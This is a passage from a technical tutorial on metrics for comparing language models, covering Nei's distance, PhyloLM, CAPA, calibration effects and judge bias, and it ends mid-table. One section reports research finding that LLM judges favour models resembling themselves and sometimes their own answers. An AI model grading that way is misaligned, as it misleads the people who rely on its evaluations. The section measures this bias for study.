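Population geneticists faced a similar problem when they compared how often different variants of a gene, called alleles, occur in two populations. Two genes drawn from the same varied population often differ, so the chance of a match between populations is a poor measure of how closely they are related. Masatoshi Nei's solution, from 1972, was to divide by the geometric mean of the populations' own chances of a match. For language models, the formula is:

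identity = expected agreement / √(self-agreement 1 × self-agreement 2)

distance = −ln(identity)

The identity is 1 only if the two models give the same distribution on every question. It is 0.999 for the near-identical pair at the start of the section and 0.73 for the other pair, so it ranks them correctly. For the original and fine-tuned models in the last example, it is 0.97.

The identity is no longer the chance that two answers match, and it does not adjust for accuracy. If two models put probability 1 on their top answers, their self-agreements are 1 and the identity equals raw agreement. Two such models that are independent and 90% accurate on four-option questions would therefore have an identity of 0.81.

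The formula also averages over all questions before dividing, which gives more weight to questions on which the models are confident. Suppose two models are certain of the same answer on half of a ten-option test. On the other half, each spreads its probability evenly over five options that the other never chooses. Expected agreement is 0.5 and each model's self-agreement is 0.6, so the identity is 0.83, even though the models never agree on the second half.

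### Tracing model families with PhyloLM

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, used Nei's distance to draw family trees of language models. They treat a model as a population, a prompt as a gene and the start of the model's continuation as an allele. The method has four steps:

1. Take 128 lines from mathematics or programming solutions and cut each off at a random point between the 20th and 100th characters.
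2. Have each model continue each line 32 times.
3. Keep the first four characters of each continuation, so that "Biden" counts as the same answer whether a model writes it as one token or two.
4. Calculate Nei's distance for every pair of models and build a tree with neighbour joining, a standard algorithm from genetics.

The prompts should leave room for variation. Every model would continue "May the force be with" the same way, which would make all of them look alike.

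The method was tested on five models descended from Mistral 7B, whose developers had disclosed their ancestry. With mathematics prompts, it reconstructed the true family tree. With programming prompts, it got the branches right but the root wrong. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, it mostly grouped models by family. Some families overlapped, including OPT, Pythia and Falcon. Yax and colleagues attribute this to shared training data from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. A short distance between two models therefore does not prove that one descends from the other.

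The distance is also symmetric, so it cannot show which of two models came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes an earlier method, MoTHer, that infers this but needs access to the models' weights.

In genetics, Nei's distance can be used to estimate how long ago two populations separated. Kalinowski (2002), in *Evolutionary and statistical properties of three genetic distances*, explains that it grows in proportion to the time since separation if population sizes stay constant, and faster if the populations shrink. Language models need not change at a steady rate, so the length of a branch does not indicate how much training separates two models.

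Yax and colleagues noticed that all models look unrelated when there are too few continuations per prompt. This is partly because matching each continuation with itself inflates self-agreement, as it does with sampled answers. Two identical models with a true self-agreement of 0.3 should have an identity of 1, but the estimate is 0.3 with one continuation per prompt and about 0.93 with 32. In *Estimation of average heterozygosity and genetic distance* (1978), Nei derived a correction that amounts to leaving out these self-pairings.

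### Testing whether an interface serves the same model

Customers who pay for a particular model may suspect that a provider has replaced it with a cheaper one. They need a test for differences rather than a similarity score. The squared difference between the distributions provides one:

Σ (p1 − p2)² = self-agreement 1 + self-agreement 2 − 2 × expected agreement

This measure is 0 for exact copies, however spread out their answer probabilities are, and we can estimate it from sampled answers alone. For the pairs at the start of the section, it is 0.0008 and 0.46.

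*Model Equality Testing* (2024) applies the same idea to longer texts by counting the positions at which two texts have the same token. The test reports a difference if texts from the two sources match each other significantly less than texts from the same source do. In the paper's experiments, the test was effective at detecting quantization, fine-tuning and watermarking (hiding a statistical signal in a model's text).

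*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the test much less reliable. For smaller models, it detected a switch to a quantized version less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, no better than its false alarm rate. Two instances of the same model could also differ considerably, even when a reputable provider served them, so a model behind a commercial interface may not exactly match its own copy.

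### Normalising CAPA

A measure that traces ancestry well may be a poor predictor of shared mistakes. Tieman and Markou ran PhyloLM on 30 current models and compared its distances with their corrected measure of shared wrong answers, controlling for accuracy. They found no association (a correlation of +0.02). After they removed each model's general tendencies, more distant pairs shared slightly fewer wrong answers (−0.09). The test put PhyloLM at some disadvantage because the models were available only through chat interfaces, where the first four characters are mostly the opening of a reply.

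To measure shared mistakes, we can apply Nei's division to CAPA. A model's excess is its expected agreement with its copy minus the chance agreement that CAPA would calculate for the two. The normalised score is:

normalised CAPA = (expected agreement − chance agreement) / √(excess of model 1 × excess of model 2)

This score is calculated from the definitions and is not an established measure. If all questions have the same number of options, it lies between −1 and 1, and a model scores 1 against its own copy whenever the score is defined.

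With two options, the numerator is twice the covariance of the models' probabilities for the correct option, and each excess is twice the variance of one model's probabilities for that option. The normalised score is therefore the Pearson correlation between the two models' probabilities for it. If the models put probability 1 on their top answers, this is the correlation of errors that Kohli uses. Goel and colleagues rejected that correlation partly because they found it hard to extend to probabilities and to different wrong answers, but the normalised score covers both. In the earlier example with two four-option questions, the score is 1 if the models favour the same wrong option and 0.25 if they favour different ones.

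Normalising removes information about confidence. The original and fine-tuned models score 1, as exact copies do. An uncertain judge and its copy also score 1, even though drawing a second answer would expose some of the judge's errors.

The score is undefined for a model that always gives the correct option a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest evenly among the other options, because its excess is 0. When a model's probabilities hardly vary, its excess is tiny, and an estimate of that excess from sampled answers can be negative.

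Tiny variations can also dominate the score. Suppose that each model in the opening pairs gives the same distribution on every question, and that each option is correct half of the time:

| Score | (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) | (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected agreement | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| CAPA | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Nei's identity | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Normalised CAPA | −1 | 1 |

The near-identical models get the lowest possible normalised score because each gives slightly more probability to the option that the other makes slightly less likely. CAPA stays close to 0 for both pairs because answers drawn from a nearly even distribution are almost random. Of the four scores, only Nei's identity reflects how close the distributions are.

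## How overconfidence and underconfidence distort the scores

CAPA depends on how confident both models are, and a model can be far more or less confident than its accuracy justifies. To isolate the effect, take two models that always choose the same answer on a two-option test. Both are right on 80% of the questions, and both give the chosen answer the same probability c every time. They are calibrated at c = 0.8, underconfident below that and overconfident above it:

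| Confidence c | Average probability on the correct option | Expected agreement | CAPA | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.905 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

The two models make the same decisions in every row, yet CAPA covers almost its whole positive range.

### Why the score follows confidence

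On a two-option test, CAPA's numerator is twice the covariance between the two models' probabilities for the correct option. In this example, each model gives the correct option c on 80% of the questions and 1 − c on the rest, so its two values are 2c − 1 apart. With confidences c1 and c2, the covariance is:

0.8 × 0.2 × (2·c1 − 1) × (2·c2 − 1)

Raising both confidences from 0.6 to 0.95 widens each model's spread from 0.2 to 0.9 and makes the covariance about 20 times as large. CAPA's denominator changes much less, from 0.49 to 0.35.

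Because the two spreads multiply, one overconfident model is enough to raise the score. These are the CAPA values when the two models' confidences differ:

| | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

When both models are calibrated, the score is 0.26. It nearly doubles, to 0.49, if one model instead always gives its choice probability 1, and nearly quadruples if both do.

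Confidence can also change which of two pairs looks more similar. Suppose two other models are 80% accurate and always certain, but agree on only 80% of the questions. Chance agreement is 68%, so their CAPA is 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375, which is higher than the calibrated pair's score. That ranking is right for software that draws answers at random from the models' probabilities, because the calibrated pair's draws differ 32% of the time and the certain pair's differ 20% of the time, but it is wrong for software that always returns the most probable answer, because the calibrated pair's most probable answers never differ.

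High confidence raises the score this much only when the models are confident in the same mistakes. If the models with c = 0.95 were right on 95% of the questions, they would be calibrated and their CAPA would be 0.45 instead of 0.73. When all questions have the same number of options, two models that are calibrated for every option always score below 0.5, so a higher score means that at least one of them is miscalibrated.

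### Temperature

Researchers often adjust a model's confidence by dividing its raw scores by a temperature T before the softmax. This is the same as raising each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. The distribution becomes flatter when T is above 1 and sharper when T is below 1, but the most probable option stays the same.

The calibrated models in the example assign odds of 4 to 1 to the answer they choose. At a temperature of T = 2, the odds are 2 to 1, c is 0.67 and CAPA falls to 0.07. At T = 0.5, the odds are 16 to 1, c is 0.94 and CAPA rises to 0.69. A score computed from answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 is therefore not comparable with one computed at a temperature of 1.

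As the temperature T approaches 0, each model puts all its probability on its top answer, and CAPA approaches discrete CAPA. As T grows, every distribution approaches an even spread, and CAPA approaches 0 for any pair of models, provided all questions have the same number of options. Once the distributions are nearly even, doubling one model's temperature roughly halves the score, and doubling both cuts it to about a quarter.

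If two models' distributions vary independently from question to question, any change of temperature leaves them independent, and the expected CAPA is still 0. Overconfidence magnifies an existing relationship between the models, though that relationship may be only that both have difficulty with the same questions.

### Divergences can err in the opposite direction

A divergence is 0 in every row of the first table, because the two distributions are identical at each level of confidence. But as the earlier examples of total variation showed, it can be large when every decision matches and small when none does. Here are two extreme pairs:

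| | Same choices, different confidence | Opposite choices, little confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions | (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2) | (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55) |
| Top-1 agreement | 1 | 0 |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.108 bits | 0.007 bits |
| Expected agreement | 0.80 | 0.495 |
| CAPA | 0.49 | −0.01 |

(The CAPA values assume accuracies of 80% in the first pair and 50% in the second.)

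Jensen-Shannon divergence is 15 times as large for the pair of models that always agrees as for the pair that never does, so it ranks the pairs in the wrong order. CAPA ranks them correctly, but its value of −0.01 for the pair that never agrees suggests two unrelated models rather than two that always choose different answers. Error consistency for that pair is −1.

Lower confidence in the compressed model may have contributed to the large total variation that Qamar and colleagues measured between it and the original, because a model can lose confidence without changing any of its answers.

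### Near-uniform predictions in models of DNA

Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026) found the near-uniform problem in practice in *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*. They trained 15 small models to fill in hidden tokens, five on English text and ten on plant DNA. The DNA models formed two groups of five, each using a different way of splitting DNA into tokens. All 15 models had the same architecture and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Within each group of five, the models saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

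The researchers first measured how far the predictions were from uniform. With 4,096 tokens, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution can be at most 12 bits. The text models averaged more than 10 bits, while the DNA models averaged about 3 bits with one kind of token and less than 1 with the other. Subtracting these averages from 12 gives the remaining uncertainty. For text, it was below 2 bits, equivalent to choosing among fewer than four equally likely tokens. For DNA, it was about 9 bits with the first kind of token and more than 11 with the second, equivalent to choosing among about 500 and more than 2,000 equally likely tokens.

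The DNA models seemed to agree with one another about as well as the text models did, judging by the average Jensen-Shannon distance. Rochkoulets and colleagues then applied a top-p cut, which removes the least probable tokens. As they lowered p, the distances between DNA models grew, while those between text models barely changed. They conclude that the DNA models' distances had been small because the models gave every token roughly the same probability, not because they agreed on the hidden token.

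The cut exaggerates disagreement when predictions are nearly flat. If we keep only the top half of the probability in (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and total variation rises from 0.02 to 1. The growing distance is therefore good evidence of flat predictions, but the distance after a severe cut is not a better measure of similarity. A separate comparison of the models' internal representations supports the main finding. Lists of each token's ten nearest neighbours had an average overlap of 0.54 between two text models, compared with about 0.4 between DNA models.

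A multiple-choice test can also make two models look more similar than they are if it is so hard that both spread their probability almost evenly across the options. Reporting each model's self-agreement next to the divergence would reveal this. On a four-option test, if self-agreement is close to 0.25, a small divergence is weak evidence that the models prefer the same answers.

### Average probability on the correct option is not accuracy

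The average probability a model puts on the correct option, m, is usually lower than its accuracy, even when the model is calibrated. In the example, the calibrated models have an accuracy of 0.80 but an m of 0.68.

Accuracy is how often the model's most probable answer is right, and m is how often an answer drawn at random from its distribution is right. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call m "expected accuracy" when it refers to a single question. They found that questions on which one sampled answer was wrong had expected accuracies anywhere from 0 to 1, so a single draw is weak evidence of a model's chance of answering that question correctly.

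For a model that is calibrated for every option, m equals self-agreement, the average sum of squared probabilities. That sum cannot exceed the highest probability on the question:

Σ p² ≤ (highest p) × Σ p = highest p

A calibrated model's accuracy equals its average highest probability, so m is at most the accuracy. The two are equal only if, on every question, all options with nonzero probability are equally likely. This includes the case where one option has all the probability and the case where it is spread evenly over every option.

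A miscalibrated model's m can exceed its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 80% of two-option questions correctly and gives those answers probability 1. On the other 20%, it gives its wrong answer 0.55, which leaves 0.45 for the correct one. Its m is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.89. If a model has the same confidence on every two-option question, its m exceeds its accuracy whenever its accuracy is below 50%. With an accuracy of 40% and a confidence of 0.6, for example, m is 0.48.

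Using accuracy in place of m can badly distort CAPA. With accuracies of 80%, chance agreement would be 0.68 in every row of the first table:

| Confidence c | CAPA with m | CAPA with accuracy in place of m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.03 | −0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Accuracy belongs in the formula only when observed agreement also comes from top-1 answers, as in discrete CAPA. If observed agreement came from full probabilities instead, two calibrated models with identical distributions would appear unrelated, and an underconfident pair would look like opposites.

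Yang and colleagues also separate out the variation in correctness that comes from randomness in a model's answers. This gives another way to read CAPA for two models with identical distributions on a two-option test. If both models give the correct option probability a, and m is the average of a over all questions, then the correctness of a drawn answer has a total variance of m(1 − m). The random draw contributes the average of a(1 − a), and differences between questions contribute the rest. CAPA is the share that comes from differences between questions. For the calibrated pair, the total is 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.218 and the random part is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which leaves 0.058, or 26% of the total. Sharpening the distributions reduces the random part, so CAPA rises even though the same questions remain hard for the models.

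### How training changes confidence

Base models, which have only learned to predict text, tend to be well calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model is 70% confident on some questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its training loss, so training should remove such errors when the model can easily learn the correction. In more than 650 evaluations on open-ended questions, nearly all base models that answered without reasoning first were well calibrated, and model size made little difference.

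Later training stages use objectives that no longer preserve calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones.

Reinforcement learning creates a particularly direct incentive for a model to become sharper. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that maximising expected reward can put much of a model's probability on single outputs. In the running example, if each correct answer earned a reward of 1, the calibrated models would average 0.68 per question, because they draw their answers at random. Always giving the top answer would raise the average to 0.80. Training on this reward therefore pushes c towards 1 and CAPA from 0.26 towards 1, even if neither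 model learns anything new. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a similar incentive in benchmarks, most of which score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that rewarding reasoning models for automatically checked answers makes them too confident in their wrong answers. They also argue that improving accuracy conflicts with reducing calibration error during training. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also describes such models as systematically overconfident, but it studies a confidence number that the model reports alongside its answer. That number need not change in step with the model's answer distribution.

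The best direct evidence for multiple-choice probabilities comes from Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They read the probabilities of the answer letters on MMLU for base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Their calibration error sorts answers into ten groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

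| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

These errors make more sense as errors for the top answer alone, though the paper describes them as covering all four options. Measured across all four, a model with 58% accuracy that was certain of every answer would have an error of only 0.21, half of Gemma 3 4B's figure. If the errors are for the top answer alone, and nearly all the error is overconfidence, Qwen3 4B's average confidence after tuning is about 97% and Gemma 3 4B's is close to 100%.

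Tuning alone raised the error by 13.1 points on average, and adding the chat template, the standard format for conversations, raised it by another 2.7. Using the template for only one of the two models could therefore introduce a small difference in confidence that doesn't come from the models themselves.

Models can also be underconfident, mostly when they reason before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 worked solutions per problem from base models. On easy mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was often much lower than its accuracy. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and overconfident on a harder set. The same two models could therefore get a CAPA that is too low on one mathematics test and too high on another.

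### Base and instruction-tuned pairs

These changes complicate a result from Goel and colleagues, who found higher CAPA scores between instruction-tuned models than between base models. They wanted to know whether a different architecture makes a model less similar to others. They compared Falcon3 Mamba, which does not use the usual transformer architecture, with three transformers of similar size and accuracy:

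| Pair | CAPA, base | CAPA, tuned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.0619 | 0.1111 | 1.8 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0167 | 0.0665 | 4.0 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.0105 | 0.0582 | 5.5 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0422 | 0.1730 | 4.1 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.0235 | 0.1584 | 6.7 |

Every score rises after tuning, and the ranking of the pairs changes. The two Falcons are the most similar pair among the base models, but after tuning, the Falcon transformer is closer to Llama and Mistral than to the other Falcon. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have tuned their models on similar data.

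Confidence could explain much of this, because the probabilities used to compute the scores were overconfident only for the tuned models. Calibrated models would also be expected to get low similarity scores on a hard test. On ten-option questions, a calibrated model that gives the correct option an average probability of 0.2 would score only 0.10 when compared with a copy of itself. A base score of 0.06 could therefore be more than half the maximum.

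Sharpening could account for the change in order. When probabilities are fairly flat, widening the spread of one model's probabilities multiplies all its CAPA scores by about the same factor. Factors of about 1.3 for each Falcon model, 3.0 for Llama and 4.6 for Mistral would reproduce all five ratios to within 10%. This rough calculation is a weak test because it fits four factors to only five ratios. The ratios are also uncertain. If the true base score for Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral were 0.005 higher or lower than 0.0105, the ratio of 5.5 would become 3.8 or 10.6.

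Confidence cannot explain why the scores are positive, since a positive score requires the models' probabilities to vary together. Goel and colleagues also found that similarity rises with capability when they used discrete CAPA, which ignores confidence, so confidence cannot have produced that rise.

Tuning also changes which answers models choose. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the answer probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning, layer by layer. When both versions chose the same answer, their probabilities stayed similar through the layers, but the tuned version ended up more confident. When their answers differed, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them rose sharply at one intermediate layer. Tuning that pushes different companies' models towards the same new answers would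 make the models more similar, and changing the temperature could not undo this. Computing discrete CAPA for the same five pairs would help to separate the two explanations.

### Recalibrating the models

The most direct remedy is to correct each model's confidence before comparing the models. A researcher sets aside some questions with known answers, chooses for each model the temperature that makes its probabilities best fit those answers, and applies that temperature to the remaining questions. In the running example, a temperature of 2.1 lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.8, and a temperature of 0.29 raises a confidence of 0.6 to 0.8. Both pairs then have a CAPA of 0.26.

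In tests by Luo and colleagues, temperature scaling with labelled questions reduced calibration error from 10.8% to 1.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 16.7% to 2.3% for Qwen2.5-14B. Their own method, which needs no labels because it uses the base model as a guide, reduced the error to 2.9% and 2.4%. *BaseCal* (2026) also uses signals from the base model, and works for freely written answers as well as multiple choice. Methods guided by the base model are a poor choice for measuring how much tuning changed a model, because they adjust the tuned model's confidence to resemble the base model's.

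Recalibration has other limits:

- A temperature fitted on one kind of question may make another kind worse. The tuned models that were underconfident on grade-school mathematics and overconfident on harder problems would need adjustments in opposite directions.
- No finite temperature can change a probability of exactly 1, so the method cannot repair an answer distribution estimated from five identical samples.
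- Calibrated models can still differ in sharpness. Suppose two models are certain and always right on half of the questions, and give their choice 0.6 on the other half, where they are right 60% of the time. They are calibrated and 80% accurate, like the pair in the example, but their CAPA is 0.34 instead of 0.26. This difference is real, because these models have a better idea of when they may be wrong.

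Recalibration also changes the behaviour that the score describes. A developer who samples answers from overconfident judges needs the original probabilities, because they determine how often the sampled answers will share an error. Recalibrated probabilities are more useful for comparing what the models have learned.

### Reporting two scores or normalising

A simpler precaution is to report discrete CAPA alongside ordinary CAPA, which uses probabilities. Discrete CAPA stays at 1 throughout the running example, which shows that only confidence changes. If tuning raises ordinary CAPA but leaves discrete CAPA unchanged, the likely explanation is increased confidence.

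The discrete score can be less informative than the ordinary one because it treats nearly even choices as full decisions. Suppose two models both give the correct option a probability of 0.99 on 60% of two-option questions and 0.01 on another 20%. On the remaining 20%, each model gives 0.51 to a different option, and each is right half the time. Discrete CAPA is 0.52, while ordinary CAPA is 0.73. The ordinary score is more informative here because the models differ only where they are almost undecided.

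Normalised CAPA removes the effect completely in the running example, where every pair in the second table scores 1. With two options, the score is a correlation, so it does not change when one model's spread widens by a constant factor.

Temperature changes the spread by a constant factor only in simple cases like this one. When a model's confidence varies between questions, lowering the temperature stretches some differences more than others. The normalised score approaches the correlation between the models' log-odds for the correct option as both temperatures grow, and the correlation between their errors as both temperatures approach 0. So the score can still depend on confidence, but unlike CAPA, it does not shrink towards 0 when the distributions become flat.

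## What the choice of measure changes in practice

So far, using full answer probabilities has changed few findings about language models. Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study models as judges, training on another model's labels, and the link between similarity and ability. They repeated each analysis with at least one measure that uses only top-1 answers, and every result kept its direction. Replacing CAPA with a divergence or dropping the correction for accuracy made more difference. The choice of measure affects the level of the scores far more than the ranking of model pairs.

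### Judges and the models they resemble

Leaderboards that use a language model as judge often leave that model out of the ranking, because models tend to prefer their own answers. Goel and colleagues tested whether judges also favour other models that resemble them. They used the 8,707 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions that a model can answer without seeing the options. Each of 39 models answered these questions once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice probabilities to compute each model's CAPA with each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key. A model's judge score is the share of its answers that the judge marked right.

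One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on the multiple-choice version, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

More similar models got higher scores from every judge, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this reflects ability, because better models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble a capable judge more. With multiple-choice accuracy held fixed, the correlations were lower but still positive:

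| Judge | Partial correlation | 95% interval | Extra judge score per 0.1 of CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.42–0.81 | 11.5 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.65 | 0.41–0.80 | 7.6 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.65 | 0.41–0.80 | 7.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.34–0.77 | 5.9 points |
| Ministral 8B | 0.60 | 0.34–0.77 | 8.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 | 0.14–0.67 | 6.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.43 | 0.13–0.66 | 4.1 points |
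| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.42 | 0.12–0.66 | 4.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.35 | 0.03–0.60 | 4.9 points |

The last column is hard to compare across judges because it depends on the scale of CAPA. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B have the same partial correlation but quite different effects per 0.1 of CAPA. If a judge's probabilities are fairly flat, all its CAPA scores are small, and a difference of 0.1 represents a larger difference in behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B's 11.5 points are therefore weak evidence that it is the most biased judge.

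Probabilities may have added nothing to this result. An appendix to the paper gives an average correlation of 0.90 for CAPA and 0.85 for error consistency, but the main text gives 0.84 for CAPA. The two CAPA figures differ by 0.06, which is more than CAPA's reported lead of 0.05. Even if 0.90 is right, the lead may not come from probabilities, because error consistency not only ignores them but also counts different wrong answers as agreement. Comparing CAPA with discrete CAPA would isolate the effect of probabilities.

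The control for accuracy is also incomplete, because Goel and colleagues held multiple-choice accuracy fixed while the judges marked free answers. Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did unusually well on free answers for their multiple-choice accuracy, and five of the nine judges are themselves instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 or Gemma 2 models. Some of the apparent favouritism could therefore be deserved. Goel and colleagues could have used a better control, the marks that a panel of five models gave the free answers with the correct options in view. The panel's marks showed that judges who can't see the correct options accept too many wrong answers, so the judges do make errors that similarity might explain.

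Kim and colleagues studied judges in a simpler way that needs no probabilities. They treated one model's multiple-choice answers as the answer key and marked the other models against it. A model's judged accuracy is then its raw agreement with the judge:

judged accuracy − true accuracy = share with the same wrong answer − share that only the judged model gets right

The earlier models A and B get 80 and 70 of 100 questions right, and both are right on 62. If A is the judge, B loses credit for the 8 questions that only B gets right and gains credit for every wrong answer the two share. B's judged accuracy is 69% if they share 7 wrong answers, one point too low, and 74% if they share 12, four points too high. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, judges underrated models stronger than themselves and consistently overrated weaker ones, especially those from the same company. For the overrated models,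 shared mistakes must have outweighed the lost credit.

If two models are equally accurate, their chance agreement with the judge is the same, so the model with the higher discrete CAPA with the judge also gets the higher judged accuracy. Ordinary CAPA could rank the two models differently, and its ranking would then be a worse predictor of judged accuracy.

Research on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, suggests that the bias depends on the judge and the task. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews this work and describes the effect as real but small, uneven and largely due to style. In one study it covers, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. In another, strong judges mostly preferred their own answers on checkable tasks because those answers were right. By contrast, *Quantifying and Mitigating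 Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that four capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, favoured other models' outputs over their own. Llama 3.3 70B also has the lowest partial correlation in the table above.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

In weak-to-strong training, a large model (the student) learns from labels produced by a smaller model (the supervisor) and can become more accurate than the supervisor. Goel and colleagues suspected that students gain most when the supervisor has knowledge they lack. To test this, they paired four supervisors of 1–3 billion parameters with three students of 7–9 billion on 15 language tasks with two-option questions. Each supervisor learned from the correct answers to half of the training questions, then labelled the other half for the student.

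On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for the supervisors. The gain was larger when supervisor and student were less similar before training. The correlation between CAPA and the gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models.

CAPA had the strongest correlation, but Goel and colleagues note that probabilities added little over error consistency. Jensen-Shannon showed the same trend with more noise. The explanation that they were testing makes the small contribution of probabilities unsurprising, because it concerns which questions each model gets right. With two options, the share of questions that the supervisor gets right and the student gets wrong is:

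(share on which their answers differ + supervisor's accuracy − student's accuracy) / 2

With the average accuracies above, if a supervisor and student differ on 20% of the questions, their error consistency is 0.43 and the student could learn to answer about 12% of the questions from the supervisor. If they differ on 30%, their error consistency is 0.15 and the student could learn 17%. Once the two accuracies are known, error consistency determines exactly how much the student could learn, so probabilities can help only indirectly, such as by showing which of the student's answers are easy to change.

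The partial correlation of −0.35 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 180 training runs behind it may not be independent. Goel and colleagues report that similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between model pairs on the same task. If only the 15 tasks count as independent observations, a partial correlation at least this strong would arise by chance more than one time in five, whereas with 180 independent observations it would be very unlikely.

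The student's starting accuracy could also explain part of the relationship. A student that guesses on a task has an error consistency near 0 with any supervisor, and it has the most room to improve. Controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models doesn't remove this effect, because a five-point gap could be between 55% and 60% or between 90% and 95%. Goel and colleagues also dropped three supervisors after some of their students got worse. In those cases the supervisor was less accurate than the student, so the result applies only to supervisors that start out more accurate than their students.

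A breakdown of the test questions is more convincing. Goel and colleagues trained a second version of each student on correct answers, to find out what the student could do without the supervisor's knowledge. They then looked at how often the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right:

| Right on the question | Accuracy of the student trained on the supervisor's labels |
|---|---|
| Only the version trained on correct answers | 71.9% |
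| Only the supervisor | 42.2% |
| Neither | about 12% |

Retraining a model on a different random half of the data changes about 11% of its answers, which is enough to explain the last row. The 42.2% is far higher, so students probably learned from their supervisors, although the questions a small supervisor gets right may also be easier. This analysis uses only whether each answer was right or wrong.

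If the student could combine everything it and the supervisor get right, its average accuracy would reach 89.2%, compared with 86.3% for the version trained on correct answers. Earlier work treated the lower figure as the limit of weak-to-strong training.

### Similarity and ability

For the capability study, Goel and colleagues divided 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. For each model, they averaged its CAPA scores with the models in its group from other developers. This average rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, including in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and on most of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which have at most 250 questions each.

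Discrete CAPA and error consistency also rose, but Jensen-Shannon divergence stayed flat and varied widely between models. The paper's main text describes the trends as consistent across measures, but Jensen-Shannon divergence is an exception. Its flat trend is surprising because it should fall as models become more accurate, even if they have nothing else in common.

Growing confidence may have cancelled that fall. Suppose two weak models answer ten-option questions, each giving its favourite option a probability of 0.19 and every other option 0.09. Even if they never have the same favourite, their divergence is only 0.026 bits. Two stronger models that give their favourites 0.91 have a divergence of 0.84 bits whenever their favourites differ. If they shared a favourite on 97% of the questions, their average divergence would be 0.025 bits, about the same as the weak pair's. If this explanation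 is right, the models do become more alike, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't show it.

It is also possible that the relationship between the models doesn't change and that CAPA rises because they guess less. Suppose two models know the same answers with certainty and spread their probability evenly over the ten options on every other question. Their distributions are identical at every level of ability:

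| Share of answers known | Accuracy | CAPA | Error consistency | Same wrong answer when both err | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
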